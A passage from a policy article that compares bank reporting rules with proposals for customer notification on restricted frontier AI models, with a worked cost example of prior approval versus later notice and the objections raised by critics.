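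A notice that an organisation has access to Mythos would resemble a cash report more than a suspicious-activity report, because the developer would only have to state a fact. There would also be far fewer notices. Officials can read 50 or 111 names, so they could require notice of every one without a threshold. A duty to report suspicious prompts would quickly recreate the banks' problem. Even one report for every 10,000 users of Fable 5 could mean tens of thousands of reports. Cato expects developers facing penalties for missing a dangerous customer to report every borderline case.

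The banks' deadlines are too long for AI models. A report due after 30 days would have arrived well after SK Telecom lost its access.

A notification system for AI would face the same kind of evasion as bank reporting. Some bank customers split large cash deposits into amounts below $10,000 to avoid being reported, which Congress made a crime. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to divide training runs among providers in the same way, and people have used false accounts to conceal distillation. Egan and Heim also recount that few banks complied with the reporting law until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, which suggests that a notification duty without penalties might achieve little.

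Banks have also complained that they get too little feedback, and told GAO that they wanted more updates on priority threats and more tips for improving their reports. Developers would need feedback too. If officials reject a customer without explaining what kind of link concerned them, the developer can't look for similar links in the next applicant.

### An invented example: 50 new organisations

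Suppose a developer gives 50 organisations access to a restricted model on the same day, and one of them is a front for a foreign intelligence service. Officials will recognise the front as soon as they see its name, and the developer will then immediately revoke its access.

With later notice, all 50 organisations start work immediately and officials get their names after 2, 7 or 15 days. Prior approval makes the organisations wait that long while officials check the names. The table measures use in organisation-days, meaning one organisation using the model for one day.

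| Delay | Unreported use with later notice | Part of that use by the front | Defensive use lost with prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| 7 days | 350 | 7 | 343 |
| 15 days | 750 | 15 | 735 |

Each day of waiting prevents one day of hostile use and 49 days of defensive use. Prior approval is therefore worthwhile only if a day of hostile use does more than 49 times as much harm as a day of defensive use does good. If five of the 50 organisations were fronts, this threshold would fall to 9, because there would be nine defenders for each front. In general, if a share *p* of the organisations are fronts, the threshold is (1 − *p*)/*p*.

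The value of early access matters just as much. If each defender prevents $10,000 of damage a day, a 15-day wait costs $7.35 million, and the front would have to do more than $490,000 of harm a day to justify the wait. If the defenders already have a model that is almost as good, early access might be worth only $1,000 a day to each, and the threshold would fall to $49,000 of harm a day.

These ratios don't depend on how long the delay is, because they assume that the front does the same harm every day. But it might find the flaw it needs on the first day. Later notice would then prevent nothing, even with a two-day deadline, and the speed of approval would matter a great deal. At $10,000 per defender, a two-day check costs $980,000, so a much smaller threat would justify it than would justify a 15-day check.

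Officials will also miss some front companies. If they recognise only half, prior approval prevents half as much harm for the same delay, and the ratio of 49 doubles to 98. For a model that can do damage quickly and has a short list of customers, a reasonable compromise might be to send officials the names and let access begin two days later unless they object. Applying the same rule to a model on general sale would delay millions of harmless users to find very few dangerous ones.

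### Objections and the proposers' replies

Critics see customer reporting as surveillance. The Cato Institute argues that descriptions of a company's cybersecurity work could reveal its plans or its clients' unfixed security flaws. It also expects researchers and journalists to stop asking models how attacks work if the government might review their questions. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only identity checks, a general statement of purpose and billing data. That information is enough for rented computing, but misuse of a finished model shows up mainly in the prompts. A notice limited to names, owners and purposes would keep prompts private but could not show what a customer did after getting access.

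Cato doubts that the statement of purpose would be worth much, because a member of a ransomware gang would lie about it. Officials can check ownership and foreign ties against other sources, though, so those parts of a notice depend less on the customer's honesty.

A central store of names would attract spies and thieves. Confidential reports have already leaked in banking, where journalists obtained a large collection of suspicious-activity reports for the FinCEN Files investigation. The FRONTIER Act would restrict incident reports to Commerce staff with a specific need to see them, but state attorneys general could also request copies, which would create more places from which the reports could be stolen.

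Egan and Heim suggest a safeguard called private set intersection, which lets two parties find the names that appear on both of their lists without revealing the others. They propose it for cloud providers that want to catch a customer splitting its work among them. Officials might also be able to use it to compare a developer's customers with a secret watch list. The comparison would find only names already on the watch list, so it would miss a new front company.

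Cato fears that customer checks would protect large companies, which can afford compliance departments, from smaller competitors. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because their rules would apply only to customers running jobs that cost tens of millions of dollars or more. The FRONTIER Act similarly puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. These limits help small developers but not small customers. A five-person security firm that wanted access to Mythos would have to document its owners and purposes as a bank would, but without any compliance staff.

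Customers may also leave. Cato notes that running an open model on one's own hardware is cheaper than splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting, and much harder to detect. The clear public rules that the senators asked for in August might retain businesses that would otherwise switch to Chinese models for fear of another sudden shutdown, but they would not help retain customers who object to giving the government their names.

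Egan and Heim accept that the United States could drive customers to countries with lighter rules if it acted alone. They want it to persuade allies to adopt the same checks, and to threaten to withhold chips if persuasion fails. This approach might work on foreign data centres, which need American chips, but no government can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. Notification is therefore most useful while the restricted models are well ahead of the open ones.
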